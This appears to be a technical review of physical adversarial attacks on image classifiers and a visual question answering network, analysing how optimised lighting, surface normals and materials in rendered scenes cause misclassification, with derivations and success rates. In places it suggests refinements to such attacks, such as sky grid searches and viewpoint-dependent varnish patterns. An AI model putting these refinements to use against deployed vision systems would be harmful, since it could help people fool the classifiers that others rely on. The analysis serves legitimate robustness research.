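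The poster shows boots seen from three directions. The network labelled them correctly at first, with confidences of 98%, 98% and 100%. Under one optimised light, it labelled them as "bottle" (15%), "cannon" (20%) and "sleeping bag" (98%).

The cost function may have contributed to this unevenness. The derivative of $\ln P_c$ with respect to the raw score of the correct label is $1 - P_c$. This is 0.02 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 98%, and 0.90, or 45 times as much, when that probability has dropped to 10%. Views that the classifier already gets wrong therefore tend to influence the shared light the most, and views that it gets right with near certainty have little influence. An attacker who needs an error from every direction could drop each view from the sum once its label is wrong, and restore it if the label becomes correct again.

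### From a full environment map to three numbers

The two founding papers describe light in five ways, which differ widely in how many values an attacker can set.

| Description of the light | Free values | What the attacker can change | Source of the derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical harmonics (Liu and colleagues) | 147 | Smooth light from all directions, separately for red, green and blue | Closed-form formulas |
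| Preetham daylight model (Liu and colleagues) | 3 | Two angles for the sun, and turbidity | Closed-form formulas |
| Environment map (Zeng and colleagues) | Width × height of the map | The intensity from each direction separately | Differentiable renderer |
| Blender lamps, ShapeNet objects (Zeng and colleagues) | 5 | Strength of the surrounding light; strength and position of one point lamp | Finite differences |
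| Blender lamps, CLEVR scenes (Zeng and colleagues) | 12 | Strength and position of three point lamps | Finite differences |

The environment map gives the attacker the most freedom. Zeng and colleagues give its size only as a symbol, but even a coarse map of 64 by 32 directions would have 2,048 values. Such a map can contain a small bright source next to a dark patch, while 49 harmonics per channel would blur the two together.

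Zeng and colleagues used Blender, a free 3D graphics program, which produced more realistic pictures but no derivatives. They therefore used finite differences for their point-lamp attacks, changing a value slightly in both directions, rendering each version and comparing the losses. For ShapeNet, they optimised the five lamp values together with the object's position, rotation and colour, 14 values in all, so those attacks do not isolate the effect of the lamps.

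The daylight model is the most restrictive. The Preetham model, published in 1999 and based on atmospheric data, computes the brightness of the sky from the sun's direction and the turbidity, which Liu and colleagues describe as the cloudiness of the atmosphere. They use a later version that expresses this sky in spherical harmonics up to band 6. For a sun in a fixed compass direction, each coefficient $\tilde U_{b,m}$ is a polynomial in the sun's angle from the vertical, $\theta$, and the turbidity, $\tau$. Turning the sun through a compass angle $\phi$ then mixes pairs of coefficients:

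$$U_{b,m} = \tilde U_{b,m}(\theta,\tau)\cos(m\phi) + \tilde U_{b,-m}(\theta,\tau)\sin(m\phi)$$

Coefficients with $m=0$ stay the same because their harmonics do not vary around the horizon. Polynomials, sines and cosines are all easy to differentiate, so the attack needs only one more factor in the chain rule. With $s$ for any of the three values,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial s}$$

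Liu and colleagues show a sky that makes the classifier err. They say that such skies are harder to find because there are only three values to change, but they give no success rate. A failed search could mean that no sky would have worked or that the optimiser got stuck. With only three values, a program can test a grid of skies instead. Steps of 5 degrees for both sun angles and ten levels of turbidity give about 13,000 skies, few enough to render them all. This would also measure what share of the skies causes an error, which an optimiser cannot do.

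### How much a lighting limit permits

Liu and colleagues rely mainly on the smoothness of spherical harmonics to keep the light realistic. This excludes a dome of tiny coloured spotlights, but smooth light can still be strange. Each colour channel has its own coefficients, so the optimiser can make the light green from the left and magenta from the right, or brightest from the floor. The daylight model rules out such combinations, but it also excludes all street lamps and ceiling lights.

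The limit of 30 rounds is meant to avoid extreme results such as turning the lights off. Nothing in the objective function stops the optimiser from dimming the object until the classifier can't recognise it. How well the limit works depends on the starting light. If every step has a length of 0.05, the coefficients can move by at most 1.5 in total. A uniform white light of strength 1 would then keep at least three-quarters of its brightness, but one with a strength below about 0.24 could go out completely.

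When Liu and colleagues compare optimised with random changes, they instead limit the change in each coefficient to 0.1. By the earlier calculation for an upward-facing surface with $\rho = 0.5$, this limit allows a pixel to change by about 33 of 255 levels, nearly twice the 18 levels that Zeng and colleagues permit.

A pixel can change more when its surface doesn't point along the $z$ axis. Only one coefficient per band affects a surface that does, while many affect a surface that points diagonally between all three axes, whose pixel can change by about 50 levels. The programmer chooses the axes, so rotating the whole scene, including the lights and camera, changes the range of possible attacks even though nothing physical changes. Limiting the length of the vector of coefficient changes in each band would avoid this, because rotation doesn't change that length.

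The limit also doesn't scale with the scene's brightness. In a uniform light of strength 1, the band-0 coefficient is 3.545, so a change of 0.1 is less than 3% of it. In a light one-tenth as strong, the same change is 28% of the coefficient. Anyone comparing attacks under different starting lights should therefore express the limit as a fraction of the starting light's band-0 coefficient.

Zeng and colleagues avoid these problems by limiting how much the picture can change, but this limit had little effect. In their lighting attacks on ResNet-34, a network similar to ResNet-101 but with fewer layers, they had to cut back an average of only 1.6 pixels in a 448 by 448 picture. The small steps and the cap on rounds probably restrained the attack more than the 18-level limit did.

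### Light that no lamp can produce

The optimiser can also end up with negative light. The simplest case has only the band-0 coefficient and the band-1 coefficient with $m=0$. The light from a direction with height $z$ is then

$$L_{\text{in}} \approx 0.282\,U_{0,0} + 0.489\,U_{1,0}\,z$$

For positive coefficients, the light is weakest from straight below ($z=-1$) and becomes negative there once $U_{1,0}$ exceeds about 0.58 times $U_{0,0}$. For example, with $U_{0,0}=1$ and $U_{1,0}=0.7$, the light from below is −0.06.

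The picture may still look normal, because a matt surface averages the light. In this two-coefficient case, a surface that faces straight down has the brightness

$$I = \rho\,(0.886\,U_{0,0} - 1.023\,U_{1,0})$$

which stays positive until the ratio of the two coefficients reaches 0.87. Between 0.58 and 0.87, a real light exists that gives exactly the same picture of a matt object. It consists of a uniformly bright dome above a black floor, plus some light that is equal from all directions. This real light differs from the impossible one only in odd bands from 3 upwards, to which matt surfaces do not respond. Above 0.87, surfaces that face straight down would have to be darker than black, and no real light can produce that.

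The limit of 0.1 per coefficient doesn't prevent negative light either. Even with bands 3 and 5 fixed, changes in the other bands can lower the light from straight below by 0.33, enough to make it negative above a dark floor. More than half of that drop comes from bands 4 and 6, which together change the pixel of an upward-facing surface by only about 2 levels, so an optimised light can become physically impossible with little visible change in the picture.

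With higher bands in play, the ratio of 0.58 no longer separates possible from impossible lights. A single small lamp straight overhead has a ratio of 1.73, and its higher bands cancel the negative part. A more general test comes from Shirdhonkar (2005), in *Non-negative lighting and Specular Object Recognition*. Take any weighted sum $g$ of spherical harmonics. If the light is nowhere negative, then

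$$\int_{S^2} L_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{l})\,g(\mathbf{l})^2\,d\mathbf{l} \ge 0$$

because a square is never negative. A computer can arrange the lighting coefficients in a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value that this integral can take when the squared weights in $g$ add up to 1. If the eigenvalue is negative, no real light has those coefficients, whatever higher bands one adds. When $g$ uses bands 0 to 3, its square reaches band 6, so the 49 coefficients of one colour channel are enough to fill a matrix of 16 rows and 16 columns. An attack program could check a matrix of that size after every step at almost no cost.

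One can also build the restriction into how the light is represented. Shirdhonkar describes earlier work that treats light as a sum of many small lamps around the object, none with negative strength. If an optimiser adjusts those strengths and resets any negative ones to zero, the resulting light is always at least physically possible.

The effect of allowing negative light depends on the material. Shirdhonkar considers ignoring the restriction not too serious for matt objects, which need few harmonics, but finds that the error grows exponentially with the number of harmonics. For example, a negative highlight on a plain, slightly shiny sphere can look like a small black dot on its surface, whereas a matt sphere averages the same light away. Negative light is therefore a limited problem for the renderer of Liu and colleagues, but with glossy materials an optimiser could create dark marks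 on an object using light that is physically impossible.

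## Surface normals and reflectance as attack variables

A change in the light affects every surface that faces it, so a lighting attack has few independent controls. Changing the surface normals lets the attacker control nearly every pixel separately. How much control the attacker gets from changing the material depends on whether it can vary from point to point or must be the same across the whole object.

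### Two angles for every pixel

Zeng and colleagues store the normals in a normal map, a grid the size of the picture that holds two angles for each pixel. The polar angle $\theta$ gives the normal's tilt away from a fixed axis, and the azimuth $\phi$ gives the direction of the tilt around that axis:

$$\mathbf{n} = (\sin\theta\cos\phi,\; \sin\theta\sin\phi,\; \cos\theta)$$

A picture of 448 by 448 pixels has 401,408 such angles. That is two-thirds the number of its colour values (602,112) and far more than the 147 lighting coefficients used by Liu and colleagues.

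The effect of a tilt is easiest to work out for a matt surface under one distant white lamp. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the normal and the direction of the lamp, and let $I_0$ be the pixel's value when the surface faces the lamp. For angles below 90 degrees,

$$I = I_0\cos\alpha, \qquad \frac{dI}{d\alpha} = -I_0\sin\alpha$$

Suppose $I_0$ is 255. At 60 degrees from the lamp, the pixel has a value of about 128, and tilting the surface 5 degrees towards the lamp adds 19 levels, slightly more than the 18 that Zeng and colleagues permit. If the surface already faces the lamp, the same tilt removes only one level. Tilting a matt surface does not change the pixel's value if the light is equally strong from every direction.

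For light described by spherical harmonics, Liu and colleagues differentiate the image formula with respect to the normal:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial \mathbf{n}} = \rho\sum_{b=0}^{6} A_b \sum_{m=-b}^{b} U_{b,m}\,\frac{\partial Y_{b,m}}{\partial \mathbf{n}}$$

They calculate the last factor using the two angles. One of their intermediate formulas divides by $n_x^2+n_y^2$, which is zero when the normal points along the $z$ axis and the azimuth is undefined. The harmonics are smooth there, so writing them as polynomials in the components of $\mathbf{n}$ avoids the division by zero.

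Describing normals by angles also distorts the attack of Zeng and colleagues, which keeps only the sign of each derivative and so changes every angle by the same amount. A change in the azimuth turns the normal only $\sin\theta$ times as far as an equal change in the polar angle $\theta$, which is less than a tenth as far when the normal is 5 degrees from the polar axis.

In both renderers, the only normal that affects a pixel is the one at its own point, because neither renderer computes cast shadows or light bouncing between surfaces. The attacker can therefore brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour. Zeng and colleagues say this is why normals were the most effective of their three physical variables.

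Changing surface normals still gives an attacker less freedom than changing pixels directly. Under white light, tilting a matt surface multiplies its red, green and blue values by the same factor, so it can't raise the red while lowering the green. Lamps of different colours on different sides loosen this restriction, but a normal is defined by two angles, so it can control at most two of the three colour values independently. Tilting the surface also can't make a pixel brighter than it would be at the surface's best-lit orientation.

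### Normal maps that fit no surface

An attacker who wants to build the altered object needs a surface with the altered normals, but such a surface may not exist. *Normal Integration* (Quéau, Durou and Aujol, 2017) surveys methods for recovering a surface from its normals and gives the condition the normals must satisfy for one to exist.

Take a distant camera that looks along the $z$ axis, and let $z(u,v)$ be the depth of the surface at the pixel $(u,v)$. The normal $(n_1,n_2,n_3)$ at each pixel determines the two slopes of the surface there:

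$$p = \frac{\partial z}{\partial u} = -\frac{n_1}{n_3}, \qquad q = \frac{\partial z}{\partial v} = -\frac{n_2}{n_3}$$

Differentiating a smooth depth first by $u$ and then by $v$ gives the same result as the reverse order. The slopes of any real smooth surface therefore satisfy

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial u}$$

This is the integrability condition. It holds exactly when adding up the slopes between any two points gives the same difference in depth along every path.

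A flat wall that faces the camera has $p=q=0$ everywhere. Suppose an attack tilts the normal at a single pixel by 5.7 degrees, so that $p=0.1$ there, and leaves all the others alone. Moving right through that pixel increases the depth by 0.1 pixel widths, but going around it through the row above leads to the same point with no change in depth. A surface can't have two depths at one point, so no real wall could have these normals.

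To make a physically possible dent, the attacker has to change several slopes together. Pushing one point of the wall back makes the surface slope inward towards it from the left, right, above and below. A depth map has one number per pixel and a normal map has two, so a real surface has at most half as many independent variables as the attack assumes.

The update rule of Zeng and colleagues does not enforce the condition. Their successful normal maps therefore show that a classifier is sensitive to fine changes in shading, but not that a differently shaped object would produce those changes.

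A further calculation could settle the matter for each map. Quéau and colleagues note that normals measured from real objects never satisfy the condition exactly either, and that a common remedy is to find the surface whose slopes come closest:

$$\min_z \iint \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}-p\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}-q\right)^2 du\,dv$$

One could fit such a surface to an adversarial normal map, compute the surface's true normals, render it and check whether the label is still wrong. In the wall example, on a large grid, the closest surface has a slope of 0.05 at the altered pixel, half the slope in the adversarial map, and slopes slightly around it. Each continuous surface should be fitted separately, because this method handles sudden jumps in depth poorly, such as at the edge of a vase in front of a table.

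Under one fixed light, changing a surface's albedo can produce the same image as changing its normals. For example, tilting a matt surface so that its normal is 55 degrees from the light instead of 60 brightens it by 15%, and so does paint with a 15% higher albedo. An attacker could therefore print the adversarial shading onto the original object, as long as no point needs an albedo above 1. However, this attack changes reflectance rather than normals, and the printed shading stops matching the shading from the altered normals as soon as the lamp moves.

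### Normals computed from a mesh

Liu and colleagues avoid impossible surfaces by moving the corner points of the mesh and computing the normals from them. The normal of a triangle with corners $\mathbf{v}_1$, $\mathbf{v}_2$ and $\mathbf{v}_3$ is

$$\mathbf{n} = \frac{(\mathbf{v}_2-\mathbf{v}_1)\times(\mathbf{v}_3-\mathbf{v}_1)}{\|(\mathbf{v}_2-\mathbf{v}_1)\times(\mathbf{v}_3-\mathbf{v}_1)\|}$$

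Neighbouring triangles share corners, so moving a corner tilts all the triangles around it and the surface stays in one piece. The derivative has a short form. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the shortest vector from a corner $\mathbf{v}$ to the opposite edge, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{n}}{\partial \mathbf{v}} = \frac{\mathbf{h}\,\mathbf{n}^{\mathsf T}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}$$

Liu and colleagues describe $\mathbf{h}$ as pointing from the edge to the corner, which would give the wrong sign. Moving a corner within the plane of its triangle leaves the normal unchanged, but moving it a small distance $d$ out of the plane tilts the normal by $d/\|\mathbf{h}\|$ radians.

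Small triangles therefore tilt easily. A sphere of radius 1 with 10,000 corner points has triangles about 0.033 high. Moving one corner out of the plane by 0.002, Liu and colleagues' limit on movement along each axis, tilts such a triangle by about 3.5 degrees. Splitting each triangle into four smaller ones halves the height and doubles the tilt. A limit on displacement alone thus allows stronger shading changes on finer meshes, produced by tiny wrinkles that hardly alter the outline.

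In Liu and colleagues' published examples, ResNet-101 correctly labelled a model of a loggerhead turtle with 67% confidence, then labelled the altered shape "assault rifle" with 87% confidence. It correctly labelled a banana with 99% confidence, then labelled the altered version "slug" with 91%.

Even with a shared mesh, the object may be physically impossible because its surface can pass through itself. The survey by Hull and colleagues describes common remedies, including smoothing and penalties for changes to the original shape, and notes that 3D printing needs a watertight mesh.

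### Paint compared with a single material

On a matt object, the value of a pixel in each colour channel is the albedo times the irradiance, which for this purpose can be written as $I = \rho E$. To change the pixel by $\Delta I$, an attacker changes the albedo by

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\Delta I}{E}$$

For example, a pixel with the value 120 and an albedo of 0.5 has $E=240$. Raising the pixel by 18 levels requires an albedo of 0.575. In light half as strong, the pixel starts at 60, and the same increase requires an albedo of 0.65. If each point and colour channel has its own albedo, an attacker can reproduce any pixel pattern on the object, except at points that receive no light or would need an albedo above 1.

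This is why Liu and colleagues regard earlier attacks on the texture of 3D objects as variants of the pixel norm-ball. Such attacks have advantages over editing a picture. Paint stays on the object when the camera moves, and its effect scales with the light, so paint that adds 18 levels adds 27 when the light is 50% stronger. But the search for the pattern has almost as much freedom as a search over pixels, although the renderer of Liu and colleagues restricts it somewhat by giving each triangle a single colour.

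The material attack of Zeng and colleagues has much less freedom, since it gives the whole object one BRDF. They took their material model from the renderer that Liu, Ceylan and colleagues built to edit the material of an object in a photograph (*Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network*, 2017). (This is Guilin Liu, not the Liu of *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*.) The renderer uses Ko Nishino's 2009 directional statistics BRDF, which can imitate both matt and glossy materials.

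That model works with the half vector, the direction midway between the incoming light and the camera. A mirror shows the lamp when its normal lines up with the half vector. Let $\theta_h$ be the angle between the half vector and the normal, and $\theta_d$ the angle between the half vector and the light. In each colour channel, the BRDF is a sum of lobes:

$$\beta = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(e^{\kappa_k(\theta_d)\,\cos^{\gamma_k(\theta_d)}\theta_h} - 1\right)$$

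The parameter $\kappa_k$ sets the strength of a lobe and $\gamma_k$ sets its sharpness. With $\gamma_k=0$, the lobe doesn't depend on $\theta_h$, as on a matt surface. With $\kappa_k=1$ and $\gamma_k=2$, it keeps 95% of its peak strength when the normal is 10 degrees from the half vector. Raising $\gamma_k$ to 100 reduces this to 14%, which gives a small, sharp highlight.

Liu, Ceylan and colleagues found that three lobes were accurate enough, which gives 108 numbers per material. Changing any of them affects every point of the object that reflects light at the relevant angles. For a small change, the attacker can only combine 108 fixed patterns of light and dark, whereas a pixel attack can set 602,112 values. If the object is matt and has one albedo, the attacker has only three numbers to change, which can only tint, brighten or dim the object.

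Liu, Ceylan and colleagues also handle objects made of several materials by marking the regions and giving each its own BRDF. They divided chairs into two regions, which would give an attacker 216 numbers to vary. Dividing an object into smaller and smaller regions would gradually give the attacker as much freedom as a pixel attack, so a report of a "material attack" means little without the number of regions.

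In the visual question answering tests of Zeng and colleagues, the attack success rate for questions about whether an object was metal or rubber did not differ significantly from the rate for other questions, although changes of material might be expected to affect those answers most. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to their limit on the visible change, which prevented large changes of material.

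### Refitting pixel attacks as physical changes

Can a change of normals, light and material also reproduce an existing pixel attack? Zeng and colleagues tested this with 255 rendered objects, five from each of 51 categories. They first made an adversarial picture $x'$ by editing pixels. Then they searched for normals $N$, light $L$ and material $M$ whose rendering came as close to it as possible, measured by the sum of absolute differences:

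$$\min_{N,L,M}\; \|x' - r(N,L,M)\|_1$$

Finally, they gave the new rendering to the classifier. The 2017 version of their paper reports that none of the 255 refitted pictures misled either ResNet-34 or the eight-layer AlexNet. The result was the same for every step size and both optimisers they tried. The 2019 version reports eight exceptions, all on AlexNet.

They concluded that pixel attacks are mostly "inauthentic", meaning that the attacks don't correspond to changes in a real scene. But they acknowledged that their optimiser may have missed suitable parameters.

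The conclusion also depends on which parameters the search may change. If each point had its own albedo, changing the albedo could reproduce nearly every one of these pictures exactly, as the formula for $\Delta\rho$ shows. The experiment ruled this out by giving each object a single BRDF. The search could change the normal at every pixel, but normals mostly affect brightness, not colour. A pixel attack that moves each colour value by the sign of its derivative can raise the red of a pixel and lower its blue. If the signs were random, all three colours would move in the same direction in only one pixel out of four, and tilting a matt surface in white light could not reproduce the changes in the rest.

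Zeng and colleagues suggest using the refitting as a defence. A system would estimate the shape, light and material behind each incoming picture, render the scene again and classify the rendering, which would remove most pixel attacks. In their experiment, though, they had rendered the original pictures themselves and knew the scenes. A deployed system would have to work from a photograph alone, and many combinations of shape, light and material give the same picture.

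Liu, Ceylan and colleagues attempted that task by estimating the scene from 500 synthetic pictures and rendering each object with a new material. Their best method had a mean squared error of 530.9, which means a typical error of about 23 levels per colour value. This is larger than the 18-level limit on the attacks and could itself cause mistakes. The defence also couldn't filter out attacks that began as physical changes, because those have a physical explanation.

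### Where the derivatives come from

Liu and colleagues describe the renderer of Zeng and colleagues as a network trained to approximate image formation. They object that such a network favours the style of its training pictures and gives inaccurate derivatives. This misreads how the renderer works. In the system of Liu, Ceylan and colleagues, trained networks estimate the normals, light and material from a photograph, but the layer that turns these into a picture has nothing to learn. It computes a fixed sum over the directions $\mathbf{l}$ of an environment map:

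$$I = \sum_{\mathbf{l}} \beta(\mathbf{l},\mathbf{v})\,L_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{l})\,\max(\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{l},0)\,\Delta\mathbf{l}$$

Here $\Delta\mathbf{l}$ is the patch of the sphere that each direction represents. An attacker who starts from a 3D model already knows the normals, light and material, so they need only this layer. The layer's derivatives are exact for the sum.

The sum takes a lot of computation. Liu, Ceylan and colleagues use a map of 64 by 128 directions, so each pixel needs 8,192 terms per colour channel, compared with 49 in the formula for matt surfaces. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels needs about 1.6 billion terms per channel.

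Liu and colleagues report that their method takes a few seconds per attack, compared with 12 minutes for the method of Zeng and colleagues. The 12 minutes are for changing normals, light and material together. A footnote in Zeng and colleagues' paper gives about 4 minutes for attacking the light alone, 8 for the normals and 10 for the material. For lighting, 4 minutes is therefore the fairer comparison, and part of the remaining difference is the time needed to handle glossy materials.

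The finite differences that Zeng and colleagues used with Blender follow a short formula. For a parameter $s$, a small step $h$ and the cost $C$,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s} \approx \frac{C(s+h)-C(s-h)}{2h}$$

Finite differences work with any renderer, including one whose inner workings are hidden, but they need two renderings per parameter in every round. The 14 values that Zeng and colleagues changed in their ShapeNet scenes need 28 renderings. A normal map of 448 by 448 pixels would need 802,816, which at one second each would take more than nine days per round. The step size $h$ is also a compromise, because a large $h$ makes the estimate less accurate when the objective curves between the two points, while a small $h$ magnifies random noise in the renderings.

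Path tracing simulates more of what light does in a real scene. The program follows many random paths between the camera and the lamps, including paths that bounce several times, and averages the light they carry. A differentiable path tracer also computes how that average changes with the scene parameters. The light on a path is multiplied by the BRDF at each bounce, so for a path with two bounces the product rule gives

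$$\frac{\partial(\beta_1\beta_2 L)}{\partial s} = \left(\frac{1}{\beta_1}\frac{\partial\beta_1}{\partial s}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}\frac{\partial\beta_2}{\partial s}\right)\beta_1\beta_2 L$$

Here $s$ is a material parameter and $L$ is the light that the lamp sends along the path. Repeated bounces amplify the effect of a change in albedo. For example, repainting the inside of a white bowl to lower its albedo from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces light that has bounced once by 12.5%, but light that has bounced five times by 49%. A one-bounce renderer would underestimate how much the bowl darkens.

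| Source of derivatives | Gloss | Cast shadows | Repeated bounces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum over an environment map (Liu, Ceylan and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Thousands of terms per pixel |
| Finite differences through Blender (Zeng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two renderings per parameter |
| Closed-form formulas (Liu and colleagues) | No | No | No | Matt surfaces only |
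| Differentiable path tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Random noise, long computation |

Halving the noise of a path tracer takes four times as many paths. Parameters that move an edge are also harder to differentiate, because a point on the floor can pass suddenly from light into shadow when a lamp moves. Differentiating each path separately misses this jump, so the program needs extra samples along the edges. Derivatives for an object's material or a lamp's strength are easier because changing these moves no edges.

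Memory is now less of an obstacle. *Differentiable Polarized Path Tracing* (2026) cites Vicini, Speierer and Jakob's path replay backpropagation, a method whose memory use does not grow with path length. Mitsuba 3, a free renderer, can already supply derivatives for materials. *Rendering-Aware Sparse Sampling for BRDF Acquisition* (2026), for example, passes gradients through it to a neural network that reconstructs a BRDF from a few measurements.

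### Few attacks on gloss

Liu and colleagues left what they called "adversarial materials" to future work. Attacks that optimise roughness, metalness or gloss still appear to be very rare, and the material attack of Zeng and colleagues, whose BRDF includes highlights, remains the clearest example. (Roughness describes how widely a highlight spreads, and metalness how far a surface reflects light as a metal does.)

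The counts by Hull and colleagues do not show how rare attacks on surface normals or reflectance are. They found 15 attacks on texture, 7 on geometry, 5 on the object's pose, 2 on illumination and 1 on the camera or other sensors. They define texture as colour and reflectance together, so an attack on gloss would count as a texture attack.

Several recent attacks use renderers that include gloss but optimise only the colour:

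- *R-PGA* (2026) builds a scene from many small soft blobs, each with its own albedo, metalness, roughness and normal. The attack then optimises the albedo to make camouflage.
- *UniTexture* (2026) attacks models that turn camera pictures and written instructions into a robot's movements. It first adjusts the highlights and shininess of each object until the renderings match what the robot sees. It then freezes those values and changes only the texture, since the search might otherwise exploit flaws in the renderer.
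- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a renderer based on BRDFs to optimise camouflage.

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) gives one reason for the gap: physically based rendering was either not differentiable or too complex for making adversarial textures. It works around this by drawing the vehicle with the adversarial texture in a simple differentiable renderer and with its original texture in a realistic one. The work with Mitsuba 3 suggests that the main obstacles are now effort and computing time. Manufacturing may be another reason, because a roughness pattern needs varnish or sanding, not just a printer as a colour pattern does.

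Gloss could still help an attacker because its effect depends on the viewpoint. In the BRDF model above, a lobe with $\kappa_k=1$ and $\gamma_k=100$ is practically zero once the normal is 30 degrees from the half vector. A pattern of clear varnish on a matt car door might therefore be visible only from the few directions where a camera catches the reflection of a lamp. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a pattern can mislead a classifier.

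An optimiser could also produce materials that don't exist. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) describes a related problem in recovering materials from photographs. Real surfaces are nearly always either metal or not, so metalness should come out close to 0 or 1, but simple optimisation did not recover such values. Allowing metalness to vary also made little difference to the accuracy of the recovered objects' appearance under new light. A picture may therefore contain little information about metalness, and an attack could produce a partly metallic material that nobody can manufacture.

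Restricting the search to measured materials would avoid this. Liu, Ceylan and colleagues used measurements of 80 real materials from the public MERL collection. A program could render an object in each of the 80 materials and count the errors without computing derivatives.

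## How often optimised changes succeed on rendered images

Zeng and colleagues changed the surface normals, the light and the material separately on the same pictures, so the success rates show how much changing each one helps an attacker. Liu and colleagues also tested whether an adversarial light still works on other networks and from other viewpoints. All the networks in these experiments date from 2012 to 2017.

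### How the pictures were chosen

Zeng and colleagues rendered pictures of ShapeNet objects. They took AlexNet and ResNet-34, already trained on ImageNet photographs, and trained both further on 500 rendered pictures per category. On 200 new pictures per category, AlexNet labelled 73.59% correctly and ResNet-34 79.35%.

In each category, they kept the five test pictures that ResNet-34 labelled correctly with the highest confidence. They dropped 22 of these because AlexNet mislabelled them, and attacked the remaining 233. ResNet-34 correctly labelled about 159 of the 200 pictures in an average category, so the chosen five are roughly the top 3% of those. Success rates would probably be higher on more typical pictures, because the attack would have less confidence to overcome.

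Each search ran for at most 120 rounds and, according to Zeng and colleagues' conference poster, stopped as soon as another label overtook the correct one. The attacks on normals and light cut back few pixels to stay within the 18-level cap on pixel changes, averaging 6.3 per picture on ResNet-34, and the attacks on material cut back none. A picture with cut-back pixels no longer matches its scene parameters exactly, so a success with such a picture might not correspond to any scene.

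### Normals, light and material compared

Zeng and colleagues measure the visible change by its perceptibility, the root-mean-square colour change across the picture:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|\Delta\mathbf{y}_k\|^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels and $\Delta\mathbf{y}_k$ holds the changes in red, green and blue at pixel $k$, with colours scaled from 0 to 1. If every colour value changes by $d$ levels out of 255, then $p = \sqrt{3}\,d/255$. A change of one level gives a $p$ of about 0.007, and a change of 18 levels gives 0.122.

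| What the attack changed | AlexNet, success | AlexNet, $p$ | ResNet-34, success | ResNet-34, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 0.0108 | 88.41% | 0.0093 |
| Light | 29.61% | 0.0258 | 14.16% | 0.0293 |
| Material | 18.88% | 0.0258 | 3.43% | 0.0552 |
| All three together | 94.42% | 0.0181 | 94.85% | 0.0164 |

Editing the pixels directly succeeded on all 233 pictures with AlexNet and on 232 with ResNet-34, with a $p$ of 0.0057 and 0.0051.

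Changing only the light therefore misled AlexNet on 69 pictures and ResNet-34 on 33. Changing the material misled ResNet-34 on just eight, so the $p$ of 0.0552 is based on very few cases.

On ResNet-34, the light attacks changed the picture by the equivalent of about 4.3 levels in every colour value, compared with 0.75 for the pixel attacks. The classifier's response to a small change depends on the size of the change and on how closely its pattern matches the classifier's derivatives. The light attacks needed a change almost six times as large, so their patterns matched the derivatives only about a sixth as well. This estimate is rough because classifiers aren't linear.

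The formula for $p$ also averages over the whole picture. If the object fills a quarter of it and the background stays the same, the change on the object is twice $p$.

Changes to lighting and material fooled ResNet-34 much less often than AlexNet. Lighting changes succeeded on 33 pictures for ResNet-34 and 69 for AlexNet. This gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that ResNet-34 is more robust to lighting changes, because the researchers picked the pictures on which ResNet-34 was most confident and required only that AlexNet classify them correctly. Changes to surface normals fooled both networks often, and at nearly the same rate.

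The combined success rates come mostly from changing the normals. Adding light and material made the attack succeed on 12 more pictures for AlexNet and 15 more for ResNet-34. It also raised $p$, probably because the update rule moves every parameter by the same amount, however small its derivative. Light and material therefore change even in pictures where changing the normals would have been enough. The row with the 94.85% rate is the wrong one to cite as evidence about lighting.

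More rounds or a better optimiser might have raised the success rate for lighting changes. In plots by Zeng and colleagues, the network's confidence in the correct label drops quickly under pixel attacks and much more slowly when only the light or the material can change.

Some of the errors are also mild. The classification examples on Zeng and colleagues' poster are mix-ups between a cap and a helmet and between a bench and a table. Such pairs make an error easier to cause, and the design does not exclude them.

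### Questions about a scene

For visual question answering, Zeng and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes containing several simple objects, with questions such as how many other purple objects have the same shape as the purple matt one. They attacked IEP (Inferring and Executing Programs), a network that turns each question into a short program and runs it on the picture. They used the published network without retraining it and chose 100 test pictures on which it had answered every question correctly.

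| What the attack changed | Success | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Surface normals | 83.67% | 0.0068 |
| Light | 48.67% | 0.0095 |
| Material | 8.33% | 0.0123 |
| All three together | 90.67% | 0.0088 |

All four rates are multiples of a third of a percent, which would fit three questions for each of the 100 pictures. If so, changing the light caused wrong answers to 146 of the 300 questions.

Lighting changes succeeded far more often here than on ShapeNet, with about a third of the visible change. One likely reason is that the network only had to answer each chosen picture correctly, not with unusual confidence. Another is that an answer about a scene with many objects can depend on just one of them. For example, if the network miscounts one purple object, the total is wrong. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

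The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. In one example, the network answered "no" to a question about an object's shape. A system that checked whether answers were of the right kind could reject this one without using the image, and the attack would then have to produce a plausible wrong answer.

### Few successes through Blender

Attacks on the more realistic Blender pictures rarely succeeded. Zeng and colleagues rendered ShapeNet objects from varying directions and again chose the two pictures with the highest confidence from each of 51 categories. Of these 102 pictures, the attack misled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6. The attack could change the object's position, rotation and colour as well as the lamps, so changing the lamps alone would presumably have succeeded even less often.

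The two counts don't show which network is more robust, because the search ran for up to 500 rounds on AlexNet but only 200 on ResNet-34. The search with the differentiable renderer cut back large pixel changes, whereas this one added a penalty for the squared change in the picture and could adjust a random selection of the 14 values in each round.

To find out which changes mattered, they divided the 14 values into four groups (lighting, rotation, position and colour) and applied every combination of the groups to three successful examples. In one, the combined effect of the groups was close to the sum of their separate effects. In another, rotation alone did little, but adding it to the change of colour lowered the confidence in the correct label by 26 percentage points. They describe one example as especially sensitive to colour and another as sensitive to rotation, and don't single out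 lighting in any of the three.

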